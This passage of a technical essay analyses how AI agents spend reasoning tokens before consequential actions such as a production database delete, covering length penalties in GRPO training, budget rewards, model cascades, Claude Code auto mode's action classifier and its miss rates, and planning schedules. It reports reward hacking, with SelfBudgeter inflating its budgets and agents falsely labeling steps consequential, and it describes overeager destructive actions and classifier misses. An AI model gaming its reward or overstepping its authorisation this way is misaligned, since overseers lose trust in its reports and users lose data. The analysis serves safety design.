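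A recovery period reduces the stakes. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that customers could undo volume deletions through its API for 48 hours. If someone paid $60 an hour can restore the customer table in ten minutes, a wrong delete costs $10 instead of $10,000. Long reasoning before the delete is then worth only $0.06, which is more than the $0.04 it costs in tokens but less than the $0.46 it costs when someone is waiting.

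This works only if someone notices the error in time. A missing database stops the business at once, but a customer removed because of a shared email address may not find out until long after the 48 hours.

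## Length penalties in training

Developers who want shorter reasoning often add a length penalty, which subtracts a little from the training reward for each token. The agent then learns to reason only where doing so raises its score. As a result, it can skip the reasoning before a delete even when it knows that it is connected to the production database. Whether it reasons there depends on how often deletes go wrong in training, how much reward a wrong one loses, and how the training algorithm compares attempts.

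### Scoring attempts against each other

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the reinforcement-learning method behind ARES, TAB and many of the other systems described here. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm scores each attempt relative to the rest of the group. *DLER* (2025) gives the general form of the reward when developers want to shorten the reasoning:

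R′ = R + L

R is the reward for a correct result and L is the length penalty, which is usually a negative number that grows with length. GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the text of attempts with positive advantages more likely and that of attempts with negative advantages less likely.

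Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus 0.00001 per token. Reasoning for 1,000 tokens then lowers the reward by 0.01. If that reasoning prevents a failure that would otherwise happen once in 1,000 attempts, it raises the average reward by only 0.001. The model therefore gets a higher average reward by skipping it, even if the failure would delete every row in a customer table, because that failure lowers the reward no more than any other failure.

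The failure also seldom appears in training. Even if all eight attempts in a group skip the reasoning, there is a 99.2% chance (0.999⁸) that none of them fails this way. In groups without the failure, length alone can determine which attempts training reinforces. The table shows the advantages when four attempts reason for 1,000 tokens and four skip the reasoning.

| Attempt | All eight succeed | One attempt without reasoning fails |
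|---|---|---|
| Reasons and succeeds | −1 | +0.36 |
| Skips reasoning and succeeds | +1 | +0.40 |
| Skips reasoning and fails | – | −2.65 |

Making the per-token penalty a tenth as large would hardly change the advantages in the middle column. *APR* (2026) points out that when every attempt succeeds, the rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty.

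About 99.6% of these mixed groups contain no failure. Summed over many groups, the push towards skipping is nearly 700 times as strong as the push towards reasoning. Without the division by the standard deviation, it would be about ten times as strong, in line with the average rewards.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes the same problem in groups where, for example, 15 of 16 answers are correct. Correct answers that are longer than average may then inevitably get negative advantages. Its remedy adjusts the penalty so that a fully successful answer of average length keeps an advantage of at least zero, but this condition can still fail if every answer in the group succeeds.

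The choice of training tasks matters too. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, leaves out groups in which every attempt succeeds. In the worked example, that would leave only the groups with a failure, where training favours reasoning, but these are just 0.4% of the total. ARES's data filter, by contrast, keeps some tasks that always succeed. Yang and colleagues run each task several times, for instance eight, and drop those that never succeed. Of the tasks that always succeed, they keep the 30% whose rewards vary most, since the router can learn most clearly from these how to save tokens. A task with a delete that goes wrong once in 1,000 attempts would usually count as always successful, so the router could train on it as an example of where to save tokens.

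### Charging only for success, or only above a budget

ARES subtracts its effort penalty only from the reward for successful attempts. Yang and colleagues exempted failed attempts so that the router wouldn't learn to reduce the penalty on difficult tasks by choosing low effort and failing. The exemption makes little difference where failures are rare, because nearly every attempt succeeds and is penalized.

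*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) explains that this design can also distort the comparison within a group. Failed attempts receive no length penalty, so they lower the group's average penalty. If half the attempts fail and the correct ones average 1,000 tokens, training compares a correct attempt of 1,000 tokens with an average of 500 and treats it as too long, even though its length is average for a correct attempt.

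TAB penalizes only tokens above a total budget, and 1,000 such tokens cancel the reward for a correct answer. If all attempts succeed within the budget, they all score 1, so their advantages are zero and training does not change the amount of reasoning. Jali and colleagues chose this form partly because penalizing every token is more likely to make the allocator assign too few.

### Charging by difficulty

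CAST scales the penalty by difficulty. Pang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Based Calibration of Adaptive Reasoning and Execution for LLM Tool Use*, first run the original model once on each training request. If the tool call is correct, the request gets a hardness H of zero. Otherwise, a judge model rates the failed attempt from 0 to 1, and H is 1 minus that rating. The reward for the reasoning behind a correct answer is

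score × max(0, 1 − (1 − H) × excess)

where the excess is the fraction by which the response exceeds the expected length for requests of similar difficulty. A correct response to an easy request loses half its score at one and a half times the expected length, and all of it at twice that length. For a request with a hardness of 0.5, the losses are half as large.

The production delete succeeds 99% of the time without long reasoning, so a single run would almost certainly give that step a hardness of zero and the full penalty. CAST would protect reasoning about a difficult bug on the scratch branch but discourage reasoning before the delete.

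CAST also rewards the accuracy of the tool call itself, with equal weight for the function name, argument names, types, constraints, values and an exact match. Suppose a delete call has two arguments, the database and the filter, and only the database is wrong. The call still scores 4.5 out of 6, even though it would delete the wrong data.

Compared with ordinary GRPO, CAST raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on BFCLv2, a test of function calling, from 83.7% to 88.4% and cut its average reasoning from 237 tokens to 175. The length component alone cut reasoning to 165 tokens but lowered accuracy on one part of the test from 87.1% to 85.5%. A stricter length limit cut the average to 141 tokens, and the pass rate on ToolBench, which covers a wide range of online services, fell from 80.7% to 76.5%. Removing the limit raised the average to 486 tokens and lowered the pass rate to 69.9%, so some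 pressure on length evidently helped.

### Separate constraints for each budget

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) compared eleven training objectives for agents that see their total and remaining budget at every turn. They trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on the simulated apps of AppWorld and on BabyAI, a text-based grid world. The budget limited tokens, tool calls or steps, depending on the experiment. The training didn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of a penalty still mattered.

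In two of the objectives, Rate and Dual, training aims to keep

P(spending exceeds the budget) ≤ δ

separately for each budget b, where δ is the permitted rate of overspending. An agent therefore can't make up for breaking tight budgets by keeping to generous ones. Training adjusts a price Λ for each budget according to how often the agent exceeds it. Dual also charges for the size of the overrun:

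reward = success − 0.5 × overrun − Λ (only if the run is over budget)

The overrun is a share of the budget, capped at 1, and Λ is at most 0.5.

Dual's success rate within budget was on average 2.9 percentage points below the best result at each budget, the smallest gap of any method. Gate, which gives zero to any run over budget, was 3.3 points below. Gate-Neg, which Lamb and colleagues adapted from the training of the open-weight model Kimi K3, was 6.0 points below, although it generally kept agents within budget most reliably.

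Gate-Neg gives −1 to any run that goes over budget. An incorrect deletion within budget scores 0, so it ranks above a correct deletion that goes slightly over. Rate caps its penalty at 1 to prevent this. Dual also never scores a correct run that goes over budget below a failed run that stays within it.

Three of the budget-trained agents also batched more tool calls when they had fewer steps, making about 1.9 calls per step with ten steps available, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with 32. Batching saves steps, but an agent that puts a lookup and a delete in the same batch can't reason about the lookup's result before deleting anything.

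The ranking of the objectives is tentative because most comparisons used a single training run. But Lamb and colleagues show that an agent can learn to respond to budgets, including budgets it never saw in training. None of the objectives distinguishes a harmless failure from a damaging one.

The table compares the penalty designs using the rare failure from the worked example. Penalties are given as shares of the reward for success, and on that scale the benefit of the reasoning is about 0.001 in every row. For Dual, the 1,000 tokens of reasoning push a run over a 100,000-token budget.

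| Design | Charge below the limit | Charge above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Flat charge per token | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Charge only on success (ARES, one of 100 steps at high instead of low effort) | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| Charge above a total budget (TAB) | 0 | 1 |
| Charge scaled by difficulty (CAST, easy request) | 0 | Up to 1 |
| Separate constraint for each budget (Dual) | 0 | Up to 0.505 |

Skipping the reasoning earns a higher reward wherever the length penalty is above 0.001. A reasoning budget helps only if the agent has some of it left when it reaches the deletion step.

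### Shorter reasoning and safety

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether shortening a model's reasoning makes it less safe. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models with shortened reasoning to their originals on HarmBench, which contains 400 harmful requests, and AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks with tools. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B.

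| Version of Qwen3-8B | Safe responses on HarmBench | Harmful tasks completed on AgentHarm | Average tokens on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 55.5% | 682 |
| L1-Exact | 58.8% | 61.7% | 553 |
| L1-Max | 58.0% | 61.3% | 505 |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 54.3% | 500 |
| "Be concise" in the prompt | 63.0% | 52.0% | 880 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 65.0% | 55.4% | 648 |

L1 uses reinforcement learning to make a model keep to a requested length. Both L1 versions did clearly worse on HarmBench. They also completed more of AgentHarm's harmful tasks, but with only 176 test cases, the 6-point difference could partly be chance.

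Zeng and colleagues suggest two possible causes: the new training may overwrite earlier safety training, or shorter reasoning may leave less room to consider harm. The results for TokenSkip, which removes tokens without retraining the model, favour the first. Its responses were as short as L1-Max's, but it lost only 3.5 points on HarmBench. Merging another model's weights with those of a second model cut its average response from 1,378 tokens to 224 and raised its safety score from 71.5% to 75.2%.

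In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained L1 models further, rewarding both safe answers and keeping to the requested length. The models became safer as the permitted length rose from 512 to 3,600 tokens. The test had only 60 hostile prompts, and the models were small.

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), models had to piece together a harmful request from a long text. Higher reasoning effort made them safer at every text length, with diminishing gains, and helped more when the request was harder to piece together. This is some evidence that reasoning helps a model notice a hazard that isn't stated openly. *RAPO* (2026) reports that models refused more often when a larger share of their reasoning concerned safety, although this is only a correlation.

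However, the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which forcing models to reason less could make their answers less harmful. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) finds that passages resembling deliberation about safety had minimal influence on the final response. Safety training mostly made the models refuse more requests, including harmless ones, without adding much deliberation.

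These studies suggest that the training method matters at least as much as the length. They mostly test whether a model refuses hostile requests, not whether it takes care over a legitimate deletion. A length penalty could leave refusals intact and still teach an agent to skip the check for shared email addresses.

### The 25-word instruction

Developers can also shorten an agent's text without training. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure their effects. In one evaluation, the instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company removed it on 20 April.

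This was a change to the prompt, so it isn't direct evidence about length penalties in training. The instruction also limited the text between calls and didn't mention hidden reasoning. But the result shows that a length limit can do harm that the developer's usual tests miss, and a failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts would be much harder to detect than a 3% drop.

### Exempting consequential steps

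The simplest fix is to exempt reasoning before high-stakes steps from the length penalty. In the worked example, the 1,000 tokens would then incur no penalty and still bring a gain of 0.001. But if all attempts succeed and are otherwise the same length, they receive equal rewards, so the exemption removes the pressure to skip reasoning without encouraging the model to reason.

Some of the pressure may remain, because GRPO gives every step in a trajectory the same advantage. An attempt that reasons at length before the delete may also reason at length before file searches. The penalty for the reasoning before the searches would then lower the advantage of the whole attempt, including the exempt reasoning. The bonus described earlier for reasoning before consequential steps could offset this, as could scoring the delete separately.

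### Weighting failures by damage

A developer could instead make the reward reflect the size of the loss. At the illustrative price, 1,000 tokens of reasoning cost $0.02, while preventing a $10,000 loss once in 1,000 attempts is worth $10 per attempt, or 500 times as much.

Standard GRPO would cancel most of this weight because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which grows with the penalty for failure. If one of eight attempts fails and the others score about the same, the failed attempt's advantage is about −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 point or 10,000. A developer who weights failures by damage should therefore leave out this division. The weight would then produce a few very large updates, and a training system that limits the size of updates would again cancel part of it. The weight also has no effect in groups without a failure.

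Using constraints like those of Lamb and colleagues, a developer could instead set a maximum rate of wrong deletes in production and have training raise the penalty for a wrong delete whenever the agent exceeds that rate. Good results on file searches then couldn't compensate for wrong deletes. But training would need enough wrong deletes to estimate the rate.

### Practising rare disasters

Training can include more of the situations in which deletes go wrong. In the earlier example, errors occur only on the 5% of lists with shared email addresses. The agent makes errors on 20% of those lists after short reasoning and 8% after long reasoning. If every training list contains a shared address, 83% of groups of eight short attempts will include at least one failure.

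Oversampling also changes the average reward. Long reasoning now prevents 12 failures per 100 attempts, which adds 0.12 to the average reward, while the penalty for its 2,000 tokens is 0.02. With ordinary lists, the same reasoning would add only 0.006, less than the penalty. Oversampling therefore helps even if every failure has the same weight.

The agent may come to treat deletes as riskier than they are, but extra reasoning before deletes adds little compute. If it starts refusing legitimate deletes, the developer can add training tasks where the lists have no shared addresses and completing the task is correct.

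### Earning free tokens

Any exemption from the length penalty gives the agent a reason to call steps consequential when they aren't. In a 100-step task, using 1,000 reasoning tokens per step leads to a total penalty of 1 point, which equals the reward for success. An agent that could label its own steps would avoid the whole penalty by calling them all consequential. The SelfBudgeter model did something similar when it declared inflated budgets to exploit its reward.

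A developer can prevent much of this by having the program that runs the agent mark the steps, based on the actual command and its target. If the agent has to mark them itself, the developer can check a sample. When each marked step gets 1,000 tokens exempt from the length penalty, a false mark reduces the penalty by 0.01. If the developer checks one mark in ten and subtracts 0.2 from the reward for each false one found, the expected penalty for a false mark is 0.02, which is more than the agent gains from it.

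An agent could still use the unpenalized tokens before a real delete to plan its next file searches, or make an unnecessary change to production data to get more unpenalized tokens. A cap on these tokens for the whole task would limit both behaviors, and a penalty for unnecessary changes would discourage the second.

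## Passing consequential steps to a stronger model

An agent can use two models instead of having a single model think longer at some steps. In a cascade, a cheap, fast model handles most steps. When a signal suggests that a step needs more care, a stronger model takes over, gives advice or reviews the proposed action. The approach goes back to FrugalGPT (2023), which applied it to single questions. An agent can choose again at every step, so it could leave 99 steps of the billing task to the cheap model and escalate only the production delete.

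The weaker model drafts an action at every step, so the average cost of a step is

cost = c_weak + e × c_strong

where e is the share of steps that the agent escalates. Suppose a step costs $0.02 with the cheap model and $0.11 with the stronger one, which was the average in the coding sessions described earlier. A 100-step task with ten escalations then costs $2.00 + $1.10 = $3.10, compared with $11 if the stronger model does everything. By this formula, the cascade is cheaper unless it escalates more than 82% of the steps.

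### What makes an agent escalate

Most escalation signals estimate whether the weaker model is about to fail. In *Do I Need the Cloud?*, Younesi (2026) tested StepGate, a gate that checks each tool call a small model drafts. It estimates the chance of an error from the model's confidence in the words it chose, whether the arguments fit the tool's format, and whether repeated drafts agree. It requires more confidence for calls in higher risk tiers, which run from R0 (read-only) to R3 (destructive). The small model gets one retry in doubtful cases, and a larger model chooses the action if an error looks likely.

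Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues (2026) trained the router in *R2V Agent* on similar signals, plus scores from a simple program that rates five candidate actions at each step. In the training data, every step of a failed run counts as a failure. The router therefore learns how likely the task is to fail if the small model continues, but not which step causes the failure.

| Success rate | Weak model alone | With escalation | Steps escalated | Strong model alone |
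|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younesi, 52 single calls | 67.3% | 82.7% | 30.8% | 92.3% |
| Younesi, 100 multi-step tasks | 48.0% | 69.0% | 30.0% | 82.0% |
| Hemadri and colleagues, programming | 91.9% | 94.3% | 0.6% | 98.8% |
| Hemadri and colleagues, household tasks in text | 64.6% | 98.2% | 41.7% | 98.7% |
| Hemadri and colleagues, command-line tasks | 81.1% | 93.3% | 33.9% | 98.1% |

Handing steps to a stronger model tends to help even when the steps are chosen at random, so random escalation is a fairer baseline than no escalation. In Younesi's multi-step tasks, escalating a random 30% of steps gave a success rate of 60%. StepGate scored 9 points higher, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.108).

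StepGate is unusual in taking consequence into account. On the single calls, it cut wrong actions in the riskier tiers from eight to two. But a gate that escalated equally often without using the risk tiers left three, so the tiers may have prevented only one wrong action. The test also contained no calls in R3, the tier that would include the production delete.

The weaker model's confidence is a poor signal on its own. On the household tasks, Hemadri and colleagues also tried a router that used only the model's uncertainty about its own words. It never escalated, and the success rate stayed at 64.6%. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also describes raw estimates for single steps as noisy. One reason, according to *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026), is that a coding agent heading for failure tends to be more uncertain than usual in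 its reasoning and less uncertain than usual in its actions. It could therefore be more confident in a wrong delete command than in a right one, and a score that pools the two kinds of uncertainty cancels the signal.

A high risk of failure also doesn't mean that escalation will help. *LEASH* (2026), which presents a cascade for computer-use agents, acknowledges that its score estimates the weak agent's risk of failure, not the benefit of escalating, and that both models may struggle with the same task. The strength of the second model matters too. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), changing the large model affected success much more than changing the small one did, while changing the small one mostly affected cost. If an agent escalates only a few consequential steps, it probably makes sense to use the best model available for them.

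Hemadri and colleagues derive a threshold for escalation:

predicted risk of failure ≥ (c_strong − c_weak) / κ

where κ is the penalty for a failure. They use the same κ for every step, so their router, like most of the allocators described earlier, responds to difficulty. A developer could set κ to the loss at each step instead. With the prices above, the agent should then escalate the production delete if the risk of error is above about 1 in 110,000, and the edit on the scratch branch if it is above 18%. The rule assumes that the stronger model never fails. If it would prevent only half of the errors, both thresholds double.

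### Asking a stronger model for advice

A stronger model can give advice on a step while the weaker model keeps control of the task. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* describes how a cheaper model, called the executor, can consult a stronger one, called the advisor, in the middle of a task. The executor decides when to call the advisor, and the server forwards the whole transcript. The advisor typically writes 400 to 700 tokens of advice, and the executor then continues. Because the advisor has no tools of its own, it can recommend checking which database the agent is connected to, but the executor has to do the check.

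Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that adding Opus 4.6 as an advisor raised Sonnet 4.6's score on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software bugs in nine programming languages, by 2.7 percentage points and cut the cost per task by 11.9%. The advisor wasn't the only difference between the two runs, since Sonnet used adaptive thinking when it worked alone but had thinking turned off and a special prompt when it worked with the advisor. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, Haiku 4.5 scored 41.2% with an advisor and 19.7% without one.

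Anthropic says the model in Claude Code might consult the advisor, for example, before committing to an approach, when an error keeps recurring, or before declaring the task complete. A routine-looking delete late in the task fits none of these examples. Anthropic also says that executors tend to consult the advisor too rarely on coding tasks.

One of Anthropic's suggested prompts addresses this with a rule based on consequence. The executor must consult the advisor before its first file edit or other state-changing command, even if the edit is a single line. The prompt calls this "a checkpoint, not a difficulty judgment". A close variant raised Haiku's pass rate on an internal coding test by about 7.5 percentage points but lowered accuracy on a web-research test by about 4.

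The rule would do little to safeguard the production delete. The agent would consult the advisor before its first edit on the scratch branch, and could then delete the customer records at step 90 without asking again. A developer would have to extend the rule to every command the agent can't undo.

### A quick filter followed by reasoning

Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most requests for the user's permission, uses a cascade to review actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that read-only tools and edits inside the project run without review. A separate copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts as a classifier and reviews everything else. It first answers yes or no in one token, following an instruction to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it reasons before making a final decision. The prompts for the two stages differ only in their final instruction, so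 the second stage reads almost the whole prompt from the cache.

| | Quick filter alone | Filter, then reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also let through about 11% of the overeager actions that the filter had caught. It can't recover anything the filter missed, because it sees only flagged actions. If the filter misses a share m₁ of dangerous actions and the second stage releases a share m₂ of the rest, then

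total misses = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

which here gives 6.6% + 93.4% × 11%, or 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had given permission. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), which doesn't authorise overwriting the branch's history.

Anthropic accepted more misses because a false alarm blocks legitimate work. If an alarm only makes the agent think longer, the quick filter's answer is probably the better trigger. Suppose the error rates carry over to a 100-step task that includes the production delete. Reasoning before the delete is worth $60, so catching another 10.4% of such steps is worth $6.24. The roughly eight extra false alarms cost $0.32 in tokens, or $3.73 if someone is waiting.

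The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something, and the results because they may contain hostile instructions. Including both made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. But without the results, it can't see the list of duplicates or that two customers have the same email address, so it can judge whether the user authorised a delete but not whether the agent is deleting the right records.

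Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. In another test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, mainly by giving it more facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public.

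*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* on besthub.dev gives a much less favourable result, a second-hand summary of a test by researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones. The requests varied in how clearly they specified what the agent should do. Some of the misses may be actions that never reached the classifier, such as edits inside the project. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

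### What the handover costs

The cost formula uses the cost of an average step for each escalated step, and an average step reads most of its context from the prompt cache. But one model can't use another model's cache. If the stronger model is first called at step 90 of the billing task, it has to process the full 120,000-token context from scratch. At the illustrative prices, that costs $0.48 instead of $0.05, which raises the cost of the escalated step from $0.11 to about $0.54.

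| Steps escalated, out of 100 | Cost by the simple formula | Cost if the stronger model reads everything afresh each time |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Only the delete | $2.11 | $2.54 |
| 10 | $3.10 | $7.40 |
| 30 | $5.30 | $18.20 |
| Stronger model throughout | $11.00 | – |

If the stronger model reads the context without a cache at each escalation, the cascade saves money only when it escalates fewer than 17% of steps. At the rates of 30% to 42% in the studies above, it would be more expensive than using the stronger model throughout, at least with a context this long. (Younesi's tasks were single calls, and the strong model read or wrote only 475 tokens per task on average when it handled all of them.) Frequent escalations can be less expensive if the stronger model builds up its own cache. Anthropic says that caching the transcript of its advisor tool starts to pay off at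 about three advisor calls per conversation.

Escalating the delete is still clearly worthwhile, even though the higher cost raises the threshold from 1 in 110,000 to about 1 in 19,000. For the branch edit, the threshold is now above 100%, so the agent should never escalate it.

StepGate tries to use fewer tokens per handover by sending the stronger model a summary of the situation with the drafted call, the relevant tools and the results needed for the decision. The average fell from 475 tokens per task to 134.5, mostly because StepGate escalated only 30.8% of the tasks. The average works out at about 437 tokens per escalated task.

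The stronger model may also be unable to read the weaker model's reasoning. Anthropic specifies which models can read the encrypted reasoning blocks that each Claude model produces.

| Switch | Earlier reasoning |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5 | Kept |
| Sonnet 5.5 to Opus 5.5 | Kept |
| Sonnet 5.5 to Opus 5 | Dropped |
| Opus 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5 | Dropped |
| Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.1 | Kept |
| Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 | Dropped |

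These rules apply to Anthropic's own API, and some differ on other cloud platforms. In these examples, reasoning carries over when the task moves to a stronger model of the same or a later generation, but not when it moves back. The API drops reasoning blocks that the new model can't read and doesn't charge for them. Suppose Opus 5.5 takes over before the delete, works out that some of the duplicates are different people, and hands the task back to Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet can read Opus's messages and tool calls but not its reasoning. The stronger model should therefore state its conclusions in visible text, as an agent should before it asks the user to confirm. The advisor tool is likewise designed to give the executor the advice without the advisor's reasoning.

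Yang and colleagues argue for changing only the effort level, as ARES does, because this should avoid the overhead of these handovers. They also argue that it makes the trade-off between cost and performance more predictable, since a larger model isn't always better at a given step. But in their own airline results, constant medium effort beat constant high effort, so more effort within one model isn't always better either.

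For the billing task, raising the effort level at the delete adds $0.04, while switching models there adds about $0.50. But avoiding the switch means using the stronger model for the other 99 steps as well, at $0.11 each instead of $0.02, which adds about $9. More effort also can't give a model knowledge it lacks. A cascade is therefore more attractive when a much cheaper model can handle the routine steps and few steps need escalation.

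### Confident mistakes and misleading summaries

If the weaker model decides when to escalate, its confident mistakes never reach the stronger model, for the same reason that an agent doesn't flag deletions it believes are tests. A program can avoid this by escalating every command that deletes production data, however confident the weaker model is.

Even when the agent escalates, the stronger model may check the wrong thing. Suppose the cheap model sends the summary "412 duplicate records found by email address, delete statement ready". The stronger model can confirm that the statement matches the summary and approve it, but the summary is wrong because some of the 412 records aren't duplicates. This may be worse than not escalating, because the approval makes the delete look safe.

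Earlier steps can mislead the stronger model too. *AgentRouter* (2026) notes that assigning one step to a weaker model can degrade the context for the next, so the quality of a trajectory isn't simply the sum of its steps. A stronger model that takes over at step 90 would inherit the weaker model's searches and assumptions from the previous 89 steps. In *AgentCollab* (2026), the large model plans the task at the start. If the small model later judges that it is stuck, the large one takes over for a limited number of steps and re-examines the context before handing back. The large model can then correct earlier mistakes, but the small model still determines when the handover happens.

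Sending the entire transcript avoids the gaps in a summary, but it costs more and includes the weaker model's account of what it is doing. A program could instead take the user's instruction, the exact delete statement, the database address and the matching rows directly from the systems involved. It could then send these to the stronger model and ask which rows might belong to different people.

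## Planning first or reasoning at each step

A program needs advance warning of the production delete to raise the effort for that step or bring in a stronger model. A plan written at step 1 could provide that warning, but the agent would be writing the plan before it had seen any customer records.

An agent can write one long plan and then carry it out quickly, reason before every call, or write a plan and revise it only when something unexpected happens. The table compares these schedules on the billing task, using the same prices and speed as earlier. The assumed token counts are 5,000 for a plan, 1,000 for reasoning before each call, and 1,000 for each of four revisions, at steps 20, 40, 60 and 80.

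| Schedule | Cost of reasoning | Time to write it | What the agent has worked out when it reaches the delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan, then quick execution | $0.30 | 1 min | What it could infer from the user's request |
| Reasoning before every call | $3.98 | 21 min | What the list of duplicates shows, if 1,000 tokens are enough to notice |
| Plan revised after surprises | $0.46 | 2 min | What it knew at step 80, unless the list looks odd |

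The list of duplicates is in the context under all three schedules, but only the agent that reasons before every call is sure to think about it. The agent with one plan follows a step it wrote long before it saw the list. The agent that revises after surprises expected a few hundred duplicates and found 412, so it has no reason to revise its plan. A surprise suggests that the plan is out of date, but a dangerous step can go exactly as expected. Adding 2,000 tokens of reasoning before the delete would bring the cost of revising after surprises to $0.51, still far below $3.98.

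### How often to plan

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, propose that an agent should write a new plan if

V(new plan) − V(old plan) > C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

where V is the expected future reward. The last term has no counterpart in the earlier rule for when to reason. It is the loss from changing course too often, which they model as k × f × (1 − Q), where k is a constant, f is how often the agent plans and Q is the average quality of its plans.

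In one study, Llama 3.3 70B acted as an agent in Crafter, a grid-world game inspired by Minecraft, and in a maze-like search task where it saw only its surroundings. It never planned, planned at every step, or planned at fixed intervals, such as every second, fourth or eighth step. In both settings, it performed best at an intermediate planning frequency. In the search task, it backtracked most when it planned at every step.

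Telling the model to "plan only when necessary" didn't work, because it tended to plan always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They first trained it to imitate 1,024 Crafter runs in which the larger model had planned every 2 to 12 steps, then used reinforcement learning, subtracting a penalty from the game reward for the tokens in each plan. The trained model scored 0.387, compared with 0.379 for the untrained 70B model, and generated 85% fewer tokens. The comparison favours the small model because it had practised the game. Apart from the token penalty, the reward measured only progress in the game, so the model learned to plan when planning helps it advance, which may not be when a mistake would do the most damage.

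In *Plan-and-Act*, Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that planning at every step had a large benefit on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on simulated websites. One model wrote the plan and another turned it into clicks and typing.

| Set-up | Tasks completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No planner | 61 | 36.97% |
| One fixed plan | 72 | 43.63% |
| New plan after every action | 89 | 53.94% |
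| New plan after every action, with written reasoning | 95 | 57.58% |

Fixed plans failed mostly where the next step depended on something the planner hadn't seen. If a user asks an agent to follow the top contributor to a software project, the first plan can only include a step to find out who that is. Once the contributors page is open, a new plan can name the person. Similarly, a plan written after the duplicates query could list which of the 412 records to keep.

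The two results are compatible. Erdogan and colleagues compared planning once with replanning after every action, but tested nothing in between. They also gave the planner extra training in replanning, which should raise Q and make frequent replanning less disruptive. Plan quality clearly mattered, because adding an untrained planner to the best-trained executor cut its success rate from 36.97% to 23.63%. They acknowledge that replanning after every action is inefficient and suggest letting the executor decide when to ask for a new plan.

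### Thinking longer or looking again

An agent that replans after each action gets both more reasoning and newer information. Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, tried to separate the two by giving a Gemma 3 12B agent extra tokens on 62 website tasks. In one version, they made it think again before each action. In the other, they asked it to check again after it declared the task complete and let it take more steps.

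Having the agent check again raised its success rate from about 23% to at least 28%. Using the same number of tokens to think longer, or to draft several actions and vote, gained under 3 points. Forcing the agent to think longer changed its action only 15% of the time, mostly by reordering subtasks. With 62 tasks, a 5-point gain is only about three tasks, but the result fits the earlier evidence that agents often fail because they lack a fact. Before deleting anything in production, the agent would have to check earlier, because these checks began only once it thought it had finished.

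Reasoning still matters when the agent commits to an action. Shen and colleagues also trained an agent to take more steps, and it learned to write less reasoning at each one. In one task, it needed a software repository from 2022, noted that the one it had found was from 2021 and didn't qualify, and submitted it anyway. The researchers suggest that longer reasoning per step could reduce such errors. An agent could therefore use short steps to gather facts and save longer reasoning for the step that acts on them.

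### Whether agents follow their plans

The program usually puts the plan in the prompt without enforcing it, so the model can ignore it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) calls the resulting mismatch between the plan and the model's actions the "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap".

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measured this in 21,120 trajectories of coding agents fixing real bugs. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. The researchers also tried removing the plan, dropping or adding phases, changing the order, and repeating the plan every five steps. They scored compliance as

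(coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear, and order is the share that appear in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases outside the plan. An agent that goes straight from finding the code to patching it has a coverage of 0.5.

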